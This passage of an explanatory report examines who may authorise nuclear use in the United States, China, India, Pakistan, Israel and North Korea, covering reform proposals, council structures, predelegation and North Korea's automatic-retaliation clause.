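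The U.S. Senate's current version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), has six cosponsors. Markey introduced it on 22 January 2025, and Lieu introduced the House version the next day. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. In spring 2026 the trackers BillTrack50 and wtfvote.us still listed both bills as in committee.

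Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, suggested a faster check. The secretary of defense would certify that an order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was lawful. Either could name a deputy to do this. Neither certification would be needed during an enemy attack. According to Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters introduced a related bill in May 2025 that would require the secretary of defense to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal.

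A no-first-use policy would go further by committing the United States never to use nuclear weapons first. Obama considered one but did not adopt it.

| Remedy | The military reports an incoming attack | The president wants to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | The president decides alone | Congress must authorise the strike |
| Certification | The president decides alone | One or two officials whom the president appointed must certify it |
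| No first use | The president decides alone | The strike breaks the policy, but a president can change a policy that is not in law |

Congress is the most independent of these checks and the slowest. A public debate could warn the enemy, and the bill would be hard to apply in a war already under way, when the president's powers as commander in chief are at their widest. Certification could take minutes, but a president could dismiss an official who refused and look for a more willing one. A no-first-use policy gives officers the clearest guide, because they would know something was wrong if a first-strike order arrived. It would restrain a determined president only if Congress made it law.

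None of the three would do much to prevent a launch caused by a false alarm. The president would be striking first but would believe that the enemy had already attacked, so the restrictions would not seem to apply. A reckless president could also claim that an attack was imminent. McKeon thought the claim would be convincing if missiles stood on launch pads and good intelligence showed that the enemy meant to fire them at the United States, but he could not give an exact test for less obvious cases.

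In a false alarm, more time would help more than a second signature. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina, an arms control advocate, want to take land-based missiles off alert and end launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart once switched off, and that in a crisis Russia and the United States might race to put their missiles back on alert. Feaver would use missile defences to gain time, though Russia and China could build more missiles to overwhelm them.

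### The case for leaving the president alone

Truman reserved the decision for himself to keep it from the military, but during the Cold War time pressure became the main reason for letting the president act without approval. Almost nobody disputes that reason in the case of a massive surprise attack, but it is a poor reason for letting the president order every first strike alone. Senator Ben Cardin argued at the 2017 hearing that a nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, where the president might have time to consult Congress. Cases between these two, such as an enemy missile being readied for launch, would still be hard, and a rule written in advance might fit them badly.

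Supporters of sole authority also worry about deterrence. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. If Congress had to vote, an enemy might gamble that it would refuse, and an ally that feared a refusal might build its own bomb. Rubio suggested that Saddam Hussein may have held back his chemical and biological weapons in 1991 because he could not be sure how the United States would respond. Kehler and Feaver both thought such uncertainty still had value.

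But all three remedies would preserve the threat to retaliate. Senator Jeff Merkley pointed out that submarines and bombers can survive a first attack, so the United States does not need to respond within minutes. The remedies would weaken the threat to strike first, and people disagree about how much that threat is worth. In January 2017 Joe Biden, then vice president, said it was hard to imagine a plausible situation in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. Merkley added that a no-first-use policy might make other countries less likely to mistake a harmless launch for an American attack, as Russia nearly did in 1995.

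A further objection to requiring two decision-makers is that nobody might be clearly in command if they disagreed or an enemy killed the second one. Kehler warned Congress that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis" in the forces at a critical moment. Officers might have to choose between an order from the president and an objection from the secretary of defense.

Betts and Waxman have a good answer to this, which is that the chain of command is already unclear whenever an order seems irrational, because stopping it depends on officers who disobey without firm legal backing. Under a certification rule, officers would know in advance what a complete order looks like. The rule would also make a sensible first strike easier to carry out, since the crews would know that someone had checked the order. Betts and Waxman accept that opponents would say the rule intrudes on the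 president's constitutional powers, a difficulty Feaver and McKeon also raised in 2017.

Changing who has to agree would address some of these complaints and worsen others. An article on the Arms Control Association's website describes a proposal that would require the vice president and the speaker of the House, who are next in line for the presidency, to consent. Both are elected and the president cannot dismiss them, but the president would have to reach two more people in an emergency. Other proposals would require only consultation. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a full legal review of every prepared option across several departments, but the president would still make the final choice. Consultation avoids a deadlock, but it would not stop a president who still wanted to strike after listening to advice.

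Requiring certification only for first strikes seems to sacrifice the least speed and clarity, provided that someone other than the president can judge whether an attack is under way. Knight-Boyle is more pessimistic about all the proposals. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, which she means as a criticism of keeping them. In a survey reported in 2023, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

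The US government has not moved towards sharing the president's authority to order a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear strategy reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a large programme to replace the warning and communication systems that support the president's use of that power. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a Congressional Research Service survey updated on 19 November, lists congressional hearings and proposals on arms control, crisis communication and space security, but none that would require a second person's consent to a launch.

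## 1998 to 2025: China, India, Pakistan and Israel

China, India and Pakistan each give the decision on nuclear use to a committee chaired by the country's leader. None of the three governments has published a rule that lets the other members overrule the chair, so the committees may not meet the main demand of American reformers, who want at least one other person to have to agree. Israel has published nothing about who decides.

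### China: a commission and its chairman

China's government said in its 2006 defence white paper that the Central Military Commission directly commands the country's nuclear forces. Xi Jinping has chaired the commission since 2012, and the other members are normally senior generals.

No published Chinese text gives the decision on nuclear use to the chairman alone. The closest is Article 93 of the constitution, which gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. The article does not mention nuclear weapons, and it could mean either that the chairman has the last word on everything the commission does or that he answers for decisions the members reach together. The first reading is more realistic given Xi's power over the armed forces, and it is probably the basis for the AI Frontiers commentary's claim that launch authority belongs to the chairman. But that claim is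 an inference from his office, whereas the French and Russian presidents' authority is stated in texts about nuclear use.

Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that official publications have offered guiding principles more than operational details. She relies on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, which also places nuclear authority with the commission. According to that report, an order would most likely go from the commission straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign. This route is fast and leaves fewer officers who could start a launch on their own or question an order.

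The commission had seven members after the party congress of October 2022. China removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, in 2023, and two more members in 2025: Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the armed forces, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of military discipline, in good standing.

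The removals did not change the law, since no public rule sets a quorum for a nuclear decision, but they weakened any claim that the commission acts as a check. Xi has just removed most of the other members, and the two-man body that remains can hardly deliberate meaningfully. Any general who joins it later will know what happened to his predecessors. Xi may also get worse advice, because Zhang Youxia and Liu were the members with the most operational experience.

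In white papers of May and November 2025, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise gives its leaders more time to decide than an American president would have under launch on warning. If they wait until a nuclear weapon has exploded, they can gather evidence and consult whoever has survived. In the November paper, however, the government also described work on "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Saalman reports that China is thought to be building a layered network of sensors, including warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars. Better sensors could expose a false alarm sooner, but China might also be tempted to fire before the first explosion, which would leave little time for anyone but the chairman to take part.

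### India: from the prime minister to a council

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. In 1999, an Indian advisory board published a draft doctrine that placed the authority to release nuclear weapons "in the person of the Prime Minister of India" or in designated successors (Arms Control Association, *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*).

The government's final version moved the authority from an individual to a council. On 4 January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) issued a press release describing a two-part Nuclear Command Authority. The Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, is "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The Executive Council, which the national security adviser chairs, provides "inputs for decision making" and carries out the Political Council's directives.

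The Executive Council therefore advises on the decision and carries out the order, but does not make the decision itself. The release reserved authorisation to "the civilian political leadership", so Indian generals, like American ones, have no right to order a nuclear strike. The government also approved a new post, commander-in-chief of the Strategic Forces Command, to "manage and administer" the nuclear forces.

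The release lists no members of the Political Council other than the chair, and gives no quorum or voting rule. Outside analysts generally assume that the members are the ministers on the Cabinet Committee on Security, who are responsible for defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance. If so, the prime minister chose them and can have them dismissed. A minister could object, and a resignation during a crisis would be embarrassing, but no public information suggests that an objection would stop the order.

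The council also has less discretion than its title implies. Under the doctrine in the same release, India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or its forces anywhere, although it keeps the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. Retaliation for a first strike "will be massive". Taken literally, the doctrine leaves the council to decide only whether to retaliate and against which targets. In practice, the council would probably not feel bound by this wording if, for example, a single small nuclear weapon hit an Indian tank column in the desert.

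The last sentence of the release is the least clear. It says the cabinet committee had approved "alternate chains of command" so that India could retaliate "in all eventualities". "Alternate chains" could mean a line of ministers who would replace a dead prime minister, like the designated successors in the 1999 draft, or a second route for sending orders if the first were destroyed. It could also include officers with permission to retaliate if no politician survived. That would be predelegation, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that only civilians authorise use. Civilian successors fit the rest of the text best, but "all eventualities" presumably includes a strike that kills all of them.

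Kimball noted in 2003 that it was unclear whether India had just created this structure or was revealing an existing one. The 2003 press release is still the main official source, and Saalman describes India's official publications on its nuclear posture as limited and dated. No published statute sets out the arrangement, so a later cabinet could easily change it.

### Pakistan: all powers to the chairman

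After 1998, Pakistan publicised its command system but kept its doctrine vague, the reverse of India's approach. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, explains that Pakistani planners thought it dangerous to name a threshold for nuclear use. India could fight a conventional war below a high threshold, and might cross a low one in the belief that Pakistan was bluffing. Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier who became a research professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

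Pakistan's army controlled the country's nuclear weapons long before any law governed them. In July 1993 President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who was about to leave office after a power struggle with the prime minister, gave the army chief responsibility for all nuclear matters, including the authority to decide on them. The army chief kept that responsibility after a newly elected prime minister took office later that year.

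General Pervez Musharraf's military government created the National Command Authority in February 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Command Authority*, the authority had one committee for using nuclear weapons and another for developing them. An army general headed its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which became the centre of the system. Khan describes the division's remit as "all things nuclear", from budgets and storage to operational planning.

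Musharraf put the National Command Authority into law in December 2007, by an ordinance issued while the National Assembly was dissolved. The ordinance, printed in full in Business Recorder's *National Command Authority established* (2007), made the president, then Musharraf himself, chairman of the authority. His elected successor, Asif Ali Zardari, gave up the chair to the prime minister, and Parliament turned the amended ordinance into the National Command Authority Act of 2010. In August 2026 Parliament passed a further amendment, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), to fit the Act to a reorganisation of the armed forces.

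| Seat | 2007 ordinance | 2010 Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman | President | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Vice-chairman | Prime minister | None | None |
| Ministers | Foreign affairs, defence, finance, interior | The same four | The same four |
| Officers | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the army, navy and air chiefs, head of the Strategic Plans Division | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the army, navy and air chiefs | Army chief (also chief of defence forces), navy and air chiefs, commander of the National Strategic Command |

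Since 2010 civilians have had five seats and officers four, so the civilians would win if each side voted together. *National Command Authority (Pakistan)*, a volunteer-edited page on Fandom's Military Wiki, says that the Authority decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by one vote per member, but this is weak evidence. The 2007 ordinance has no voting rule, and its fourth section makes one seem almost pointless: "All the powers and functions of the Authority shall vest in the Chairman". The chairman could also delegate any or all of them to the head of the Strategic Plans Division or anyone else he thought suitable. Khan's account of the 2010 Act indicates that the power to delegate survived and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could also receive delegated powers.

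If the rest of that section survived too, Pakistan's prime minister has something close to sole authority in law, but few specialists believe a prime minister has it in practice. When Zardari gave up the chair, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center argued that it made no difference which civilian held it, because "the decision making power rests in uniform". He added that closed-door votes on national security had always been heavily weighted. Khan, who has an army background, largely agrees. He finds it hard to believe that Nawaz Sharif, who was prime minister from 2013 to 2017 and often at odds with the generals, had complete command over sensitive nuclear questions.

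### The army chief's new powers

The 27th constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's position further. Its main proposals, according to Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?*, were to make the army chief also chief of defence forces, above the other services, to abolish the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and to put a new officer in command of a National Strategic Command. Removing the chief of defence forces now takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, according to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, whereas a simple majority can remove a prime minister.

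A companion law, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), governs the new strategic commander. The prime minister appoints the commander, who must be an army general, for three years on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the choice. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed the first commander, General Aamer Raza, in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026). Raza, previously the army's chief of the general staff, took office on 27 July.

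Commentators disagree about how Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment affected authority over nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) expected Munir to have full command over the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the stockpile. A Foreign Policy article said the amendment upended nuclear command. A reply in Asia Times objected that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority and that nothing in the amendment "transfers nuclear-use authority to any uniformed office".

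The reply is right about authorisation. Its critics are talking mainly about custody, planning and execution, where the army chief clearly gained power. But the legislation of August 2026 makes the reply less reassuring. It amends the 2010 Act to replace the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the army chief throughout. If Khan describes the delegation clause correctly, a prime minister can now lawfully hand some or all of the authority's powers to Munir. The prime minister would have to choose to do so, but Pakistani prime ministers have not always been free to refuse their army chiefs.

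Parliament passed a second law on the same day. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the chief of defence forces "operational command and control" of the armed forces and oversight of matters with "strategic implications". It overrides any inconsistent law but does not mention nuclear weapons or the National Command Authority. The natural reading is that the prime minister authorises nuclear use and the chief directs the forces that carry it out. But the 2007 ordinance also had a clause overriding other laws. If both clauses are in force, the prime minister and the chief could each cite a statute to support his position in a dispute.

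### Short-range weapons in wartime

Pakistan's hardest problem of control comes from the Nasr missile, which it introduced in 2011 and which has a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres. Pakistan built it to stop a sudden Indian armoured attack, so in a war the launchers would have to be near the front, where the enemy could overrun them or cut them off from headquarters.

Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority would keep central control of every weapon, including these, in all conditions of war. Khan partly supports that claim. In peacetime the warheads are stored separately from their missiles. They probably have built-in codes, which the Strategic Plans Division would release only after the authority had approved the use of the warheads. Commanders of nearby conventional troops have no part in the decision.

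Khan nevertheless doubts that control would stay so tight, and describes three choices in a crisis.

| Choice | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Send out assembled weapons, with instructions for lost contact | They can fire even if headquarters falls silent | A commander may fire by mistake or without authority |
| Send out the parts and assemble them only on order | An accidental or unauthorised launch is much harder | A surprise attack may come before the weapons are ready |
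| Leave everything in storage | Control is as firm as in peacetime | The weapons no longer deter an invasion |

He thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to rely on the second choice. He considers the third the most stable but expects it to weaken deterrence. The system could therefore move towards "partial pre-delegation", in which officers who physically hold the weapons have standing instructions for what to do if communications break down. If Indian forces were advancing, he expects that ensuring the weapons work would take priority over preventing their misuse.

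The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an official can truthfully promise that the authority will keep control in all conditions if the authority has written the instructions for when contact is lost. In much the same way, Johnson could say in 1964 that only a president released American weapons. Where the codes are kept is the better test of central control. If the Strategic Plans Division keeps them until the authority approves a strike, an isolated officer cannot fire. If it sends them out with the launchers, the officer can fire, and central control depends on obedience. Pakistan has not disclosed which it would do, and it may not have decided. It tested a nuclear-capable cruise missile from an underwater platform in 2017, and putting such missiles on submarines will force it to make the same choice.

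### Israel: no weapons, so no rule

Israel's official position since the 1960s has been that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. While it maintains this position, it cannot announce that only the prime minister may order their use, or promise that a human will always decide, because either statement would confirm that it has them.

In November 2023, Amichay Eliyahu, Israel's heritage minister, suggested in a radio interview that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one possibility. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the remark divorced from reality and suspended Eliyahu from cabinet meetings. Because of Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons, he could not answer, as a British or French government could have, that such a minister has no say in their use.

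Outsiders' knowledge of who controls Israel's nuclear weapons comes from historians and former officials, who generally describe the prime minister as the central figure. David Ben-Gurion and Levi Eshkol, who led Israel while it developed the bomb, were also defence ministers for most of that time. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission answers to the prime minister. According to some accounts, the defence minister must also agree to any use, but no published document confirms this.

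The best-known episode dates from 7 October 1973, the second day of a war that Israel seemed to be losing. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, described it to the historian Avner Cohen in 2008. At the end of a meeting in Prime Minister Golda Meir's office, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed starting preparations for a nuclear demonstration, to save time if Israel needed one. Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, objected, and Meir told Dayan to forget it. The journalist Seymour Hersh had given a very different account in 1991, in which Meir and a few ministers agreed to arm nuclear weapons.

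Azaryahu was not in the room. He heard the story from Galili that day and told it 35 years later, so some details may be wrong. But in both his account and Hersh's, the question went to the prime minister and a handful of ministers. If Azaryahu was right, the prime minister stopped a frightened colleague by refusing, and the objections of two others made that easier.

### Is a council safer than one person?

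People who prefer a council argue that several people are less likely than one to make the same mistake. How much a council helps depends on the voting rule and on whether its members think for themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a 20% chance of ordering a strike on false evidence and a 20% chance of refusing a justified retaliation, and that four equally fallible colleagues join the decision.

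| Who decides | Mistaken strike goes ahead | Justified retaliation fails |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 20% | 20% |
| A majority of five independent members | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Five independent members who must all agree | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five members who always follow the chair | 20% | 20% |

A majority vote reduces both errors. Requiring unanimity would almost rule out a mistaken strike but would also block most justified retaliation, which is a form of the always/never dilemma. A council that always follows its chair has the same error rates as the leader alone. If the members thought independently half the time and copied the chair the other half, a majority would approve about 13% of mistaken strikes.

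The figures for independent members are optimistic even if nobody fears the chair, because the members would all hear the same briefing. If the warning system had misread a satellite signal, all five ministers would start from the same false information, as the American command posts did in June 1980. A council is better at catching errors of judgement, such as panic, anger or a misreading of the enemy's motives. Meir's colleagues, for example, questioned whether Israel's position was desperate enough for Dayan's plan.

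Sceptics think that councils mostly endorse what the leader wants. Their best evidence is the Chinese commission, whose chairman has removed most of its members. The Indian case is less clear. A prime minister in a coalition government might need the support of ministers from other parties, while one with a large majority could probably count on agreement. The sceptics are right that Pakistan's formal council may not be where the decision is made, but the pressure there would probably come from the army chief rather than the prime minister, who chairs the council. The council could then fail by endorsing the choice of the army chief, who is officially the prime minister's subordinate.

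India and China also have more time to hold a meeting than Pakistan does, because they have promised to wait for an attack before using nuclear weapons. Pakistan might have to decide while Indian tanks were approaching its launchers, and a meeting of all nine members would itself be a target.

India's wording offers one protection that does not depend on ministers standing up to the prime minister. Only the Political Council can authorise use, so an order from the prime minister alone would be irregular, and the head of the Strategic Forces Command would have a reason to refuse it. American officers have no such reason, because an order from the president alone is the normal procedure. The protection works only if the commander can find out whether the council has met, and India has not published how the commander would verify this.

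## 2013 to 2026: North Korea's leader and automatic retaliation

North Korea is secretive about its armed forces, but its published laws are unusually explicit about who may order the use of nuclear weapons. They give the leader, Kim Jong Un, command of the weapons and let him delegate the decision to use them. Under these laws, a nuclear strike will also follow "automatically" if an attack endangers the command system.

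### From supreme commander to head of state

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted a law on the country's nuclear status on 1 April 2013. Cheon, who studied the command system for the Nautilus Institute, writes that the law reserved final approval of nuclear use to the supreme commander of the armed forces, who was Kim. According to SBS's *'Threat to peace, security'*, the law allowed North Korea to use the weapons to repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state, and to retaliate.

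Within days, a spokesman for the General Staff said that the military had received final approval for a nuclear strike, according to NK News' *North Korean Military 'Has Approval' To Launch Nuclear Attacks on U.S*. The United States had just announced that it was sending missile defences to Guam, so the North Korean statement may have been bluster. If it was true, Kim had approved an attack and may have let the generals decide when to launch it, which would be a form of predelegation.

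On 8 September 2022 the Assembly replaced the 2013 law with a more detailed one. Article 3 puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, in the translation TASS quoted. North Korean state media use that English title for the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's highest state body. The chairman has "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons", according to AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* (2022). Article 3 also creates a command organisation to assist him.

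Kim held both posts, so the person in command did not change. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu argues that the new title moved the decision from the military to the national level, where political consequences would also count. That is a fair reading of the text, but there is little reason to think the new title changed how Kim decides.

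The 2022 law also widened the conditions for nuclear use so much that they hardly limit Kim's discretion. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions. North Korea may strike first if it detects an imminent attack, even a conventional one, on its leadership or nuclear command. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes two other conditions, a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" and the need for "taking the initiative in war".

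### The automatic clause

The last clause of Article 3 applies if hostile forces attack and put the nuclear command and control system "in danger". It then calls for a nuclear strike, which "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance". The targets include the enemy's command and the place the attack came from. Davenport notes that North Korea had not made such a provision before.

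The clause is a response to the threat of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. One South Korean war plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the North Korean leadership, and South Korean and American forces have simulated such strikes in joint exercises. If only Kim could order nuclear use, an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing him quickly. North Korea uses the clause to warn that it would launch its missiles even if he were killed.

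The conditions for use give Kim a choice, but the automatic clause uses the mandatory "shall" and has a broad trigger. It can apply after a non-nuclear attack, even if Kim is alive and still in contact.

If a South Korean missile destroyed a command bunker in the first hour of a conventional war, the command system would be in danger and the clause would call for an immediate nuclear strike, even if Kim were safe elsewhere and able to give orders. But Article 3 also leaves all decisive powers to Kim, who might want to wait. It does not specify which provision prevails or who determines that the danger exists.

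### Article 89 of the 2026 constitution

In September 2023 the Assembly added its policy of building up nuclear forces to the constitution, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The constitution's article on command still gave the chairman authority over "all armed forces" without mentioning nuclear weapons.

That changed when the Assembly revised the constitution again on 23 March 2026. North Korea had kept the constitution offline since March 2024, so outsiders first read the new version in May, when South Korea's Ministry of Unification released a copy. The official North Korean website Naenara posted the full text on 10 November (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). That text matches the South Korean copy, according to Cole (2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

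Article 89 of North Korea's constitution makes the chairman supreme commander of all the armed forces and gives him "command authority over the state nuclear forces", as translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. It also says he "may delegate" the decision to use these forces to a national organisation for nuclear command. The American, French and Chinese constitutions do not mention nuclear weapons.

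Under the constitution, Kim "may" delegate the decision, so he can also keep it to himself. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) at one point translates the word as "should", which would make delegation an instruction. But the institute's own side-by-side translation has "may", as does the account of the Naenara text in Sputnik's Chinese-language news report *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026).

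Article 89 puts no conditions on delegation. Kim could hand over authority for the decision in the middle of a war, or sign a permission in advance that takes effect only if he dies. It is also unclear who would receive that authority. The obvious candidate is the command organisation from the 2022 law, which 38 North's *Quick Take* calls the Nuclear Forces Command and places under the State Affairs Commission. In a commentary for APLN, Lee guesses that its members might include senior party officials and military commanders, but North Korea has not published a list.

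The constitution's articles on the chairman do not name a successor either. If Kim died without delegating the authority to order a nuclear strike, nobody else would have a clear constitutional right to order one. The automatic clause would then be the main legal basis for retaliation.

North Korea's constitution barely restrains Kim. The Assembly elects the chairman but, as 38 North points out, can no longer remove him. He can veto its laws and dismiss its members. The constitution also puts the whole state under the ruling party, which Kim leads and whose current charter is not public. Article 89 therefore probably serves more to warn foreign governments and make clear to North Korean officers whose orders to follow than to limit what Kim may do.

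### What was new in May 2026

When the South Korean copy appeared, several news outlets reported that North Korea had just adopted a rule of automatic retaliation if Kim was killed. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quoted a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear policy law. It also quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who thought the rule "may have been policy before" but carried more emphasis now that it was in the constitution. Fox News called the rule an "updated provision" and reported that South Korea's intelligence service had briefed officials on it.

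The reports of May 2026 quoted a clause that was more than three years old. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* had printed almost the same words in September 2022, with differences small enough to come from translation. The reports seem to have merged the 2022 law with the 2026 constitution. Neither Article 89 nor the constitution's chapter on national defence contains a clause on automatic retaliation.

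| Text | Who commands | Who else may order use | Automatic strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | The supreme commander, who gives final approval | Nobody | No |
| 2022 law, Article 3 | The chairman, with "all decisive powers" | Nobody by name; an organisation assists the chairman | Yes, if an attack endangers command and control |
| 2023 constitution, Article 103 | The chairman, over all armed forces | Not mentioned | No |
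| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | The chairman, over nuclear forces specifically | A state nuclear command body, if the chairman delegates | No |

There is a stronger case that the power to delegate is new. The Institute for the Study of War considers Article 89 the first North Korean mention of delegating nuclear use. 38 North argues instead that the 2022 law already provided for it and that the plans had probably existed for years. The institute is right about the wording, because the 2022 article created a body to assist Kim but did not say that he could hand the decision to it. But 38 North is probably right about the planning, because a government that feared an attack on its leadership enough to write the automatic clause is unlikely to have waited until 2026 to consider who would act if Kim were dead.

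Lankov linked the change to American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership. The attacks might explain why North Korea wanted to draw attention to delegation in 2026, but they cannot explain a clause from 2022.

### What "automatically" could mean

The automatic clause might describe a machine that launches missiles, a standing order to officers, or a threat with nothing behind it.

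In the APLN commentary, Lee favours reading the clause as a reference to an automatic system. He compares it to Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation after the leadership was dead, and thinks it would be excessive to read it as predelegation. He expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term if its technology allows. The comparison is imperfect, because in the most common account of Perimeter a human crew made the last decision. Lee also considers North Korea's early-warning system weak. This is only a partial obstacle, since explosions on a country's own territory are easier to detect than missiles in flight, but an automatic retaliation system would still have to distinguish an attack on the command network from a power cut or a broken cable.

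If the clause is a standing order, Kim approves a plan in peacetime and officers carry it out when its conditions are met. The strike is automatic in the sense that it needs no further decision from him, though people still have to launch it. The words "operation plan decided in advance" fit this reading, which is close to how 38 North understands the 2022 law. Such an order would resemble the advance instructions that President Eisenhower gave American commanders. The political difficulty is that a dictator who wants retaliation to remain possible after his death has to trust some officers with usable weapons while he is alive. The Institute for the Study of War describes this as a balance between Kim's wish for absolute control and his need to be able to retaliate, and adds that outsiders do not know how willing he is to delegate.

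The clause could also work as a bluff, because South Korea and the United States cannot safely test it. North Korea's decision to publish it is not evidence either way, since a bluff and a real arrangement both deter only if the enemy knows about them.

| Reading | What follows an attack on the command system | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Machine trigger | Sensors or software send the launch order | A fault or a conventional explosion looks like the attack in the plan |
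| Standing order | Officers launch under a plan Kim has approved | An officer who has lost contact misjudges what has happened |
| Threat only | Nothing, unless somebody takes command in time | An enemy suspects a bluff and attacks |

### What the exercises support

North Korean state media have described two drills of the command system in some detail. In the first, units spent 18 March 2023 practising how to issue and receive a nuclear attack order "under various simulated emergency circumstances", according to North Korea Leadership Watch's *KJU Supervises Tactical Nuclear Counterattack Drill*. On 19 March, before launching a missile with a mock warhead, they inspected the system for authenticating the final order and approving the launch.

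The second drill, on 22 April 2024, was the first test of a command system called the "nuclear trigger". The drill followed an ordinary chain of command, although the system's name suggests a machine that fires by itself. It began with a nuclear crisis alert called Hwasan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[News Terms] North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'*. The units then activated the command system and fired large rockets with mock nuclear warheads. NK News reported that they launched four rockets at once, and described the exercise as a test of whether Kim could keep control of weapons spread across the country. Davenport says in *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* (2024) that the system also lets rocket launchers switch from conventional to nuclear ammunition.

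A later report suggests that the chain of command still needed work. An unnamed military source told Daily NK that a nuclear supervisory command had ordered missile and artillery units to hold joint manoeuvres, partly to clarify who commanded whom. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the problem is plausible given the size of the arsenal and the way it is deployed. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the country has roughly 60 to 100 weapons, and hiding mobile launchers in remote areas to protect them from attack also makes it harder to send them orders.

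If the state media accounts are accurate, North Korea has procedures for sending an order and checking that it is genuine. That makes a pure bluff a little less likely, since some of the same procedures would work for a standing order. But both drills practised the normal route, with Kim present and in charge. The "emergency circumstances" of 2023 may have included the loss of the leader, but the published accounts do not mention that, or any sensors that could start a launch. The clause therefore most likely refers to a standing order to officers, although almost all the evidence comes from a government that wants its enemies to believe in the system.

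### Why one legal order can hold all three

Kim's exclusive command can be consistent with delegation and automatic retaliation because both can draw their authority from him. He commands the forces, may delegate the decision to others, and can approve the plan that runs without him. Command could therefore still legally belong to Kim alone when an officer, or even a machine, launches the missiles. Someone who read only the sentence on command would reasonably expect every launch to require a new order from him.

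The Soviet officer Valery Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that a leader sure of retaliation can wait. His argument is weaker for North Korea, because its clause on automatic retaliation requires neither a nuclear explosion nor a loss of contact. During a conventional war, a strike on an ordinary military headquarters might seem to meet the clause's condition. South Korea and the United States might respond to the clause by sparing command posts, as North Korea presumably hopes, or by planning to hit the nuclear launchers at the same time as the command posts, which would make it harder to keep a war limited.

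North Korea is not known to have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association's list of July 2026 includes no such pledge from it, and neither Article 3 nor Article 89 requires a person to approve each strike. Kim told the ruling party's congress in February 2026 to develop AI for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. If "automatically" in the retaliation clause refers to a standing order, North Korea could promise human control without changing its law, because an officer would still decide whether to launch, but the promise would conflict with the clause if the word refers to a machine that needs nobody's approval.

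## 2021 to 2024: the first pledges that no machine will decide

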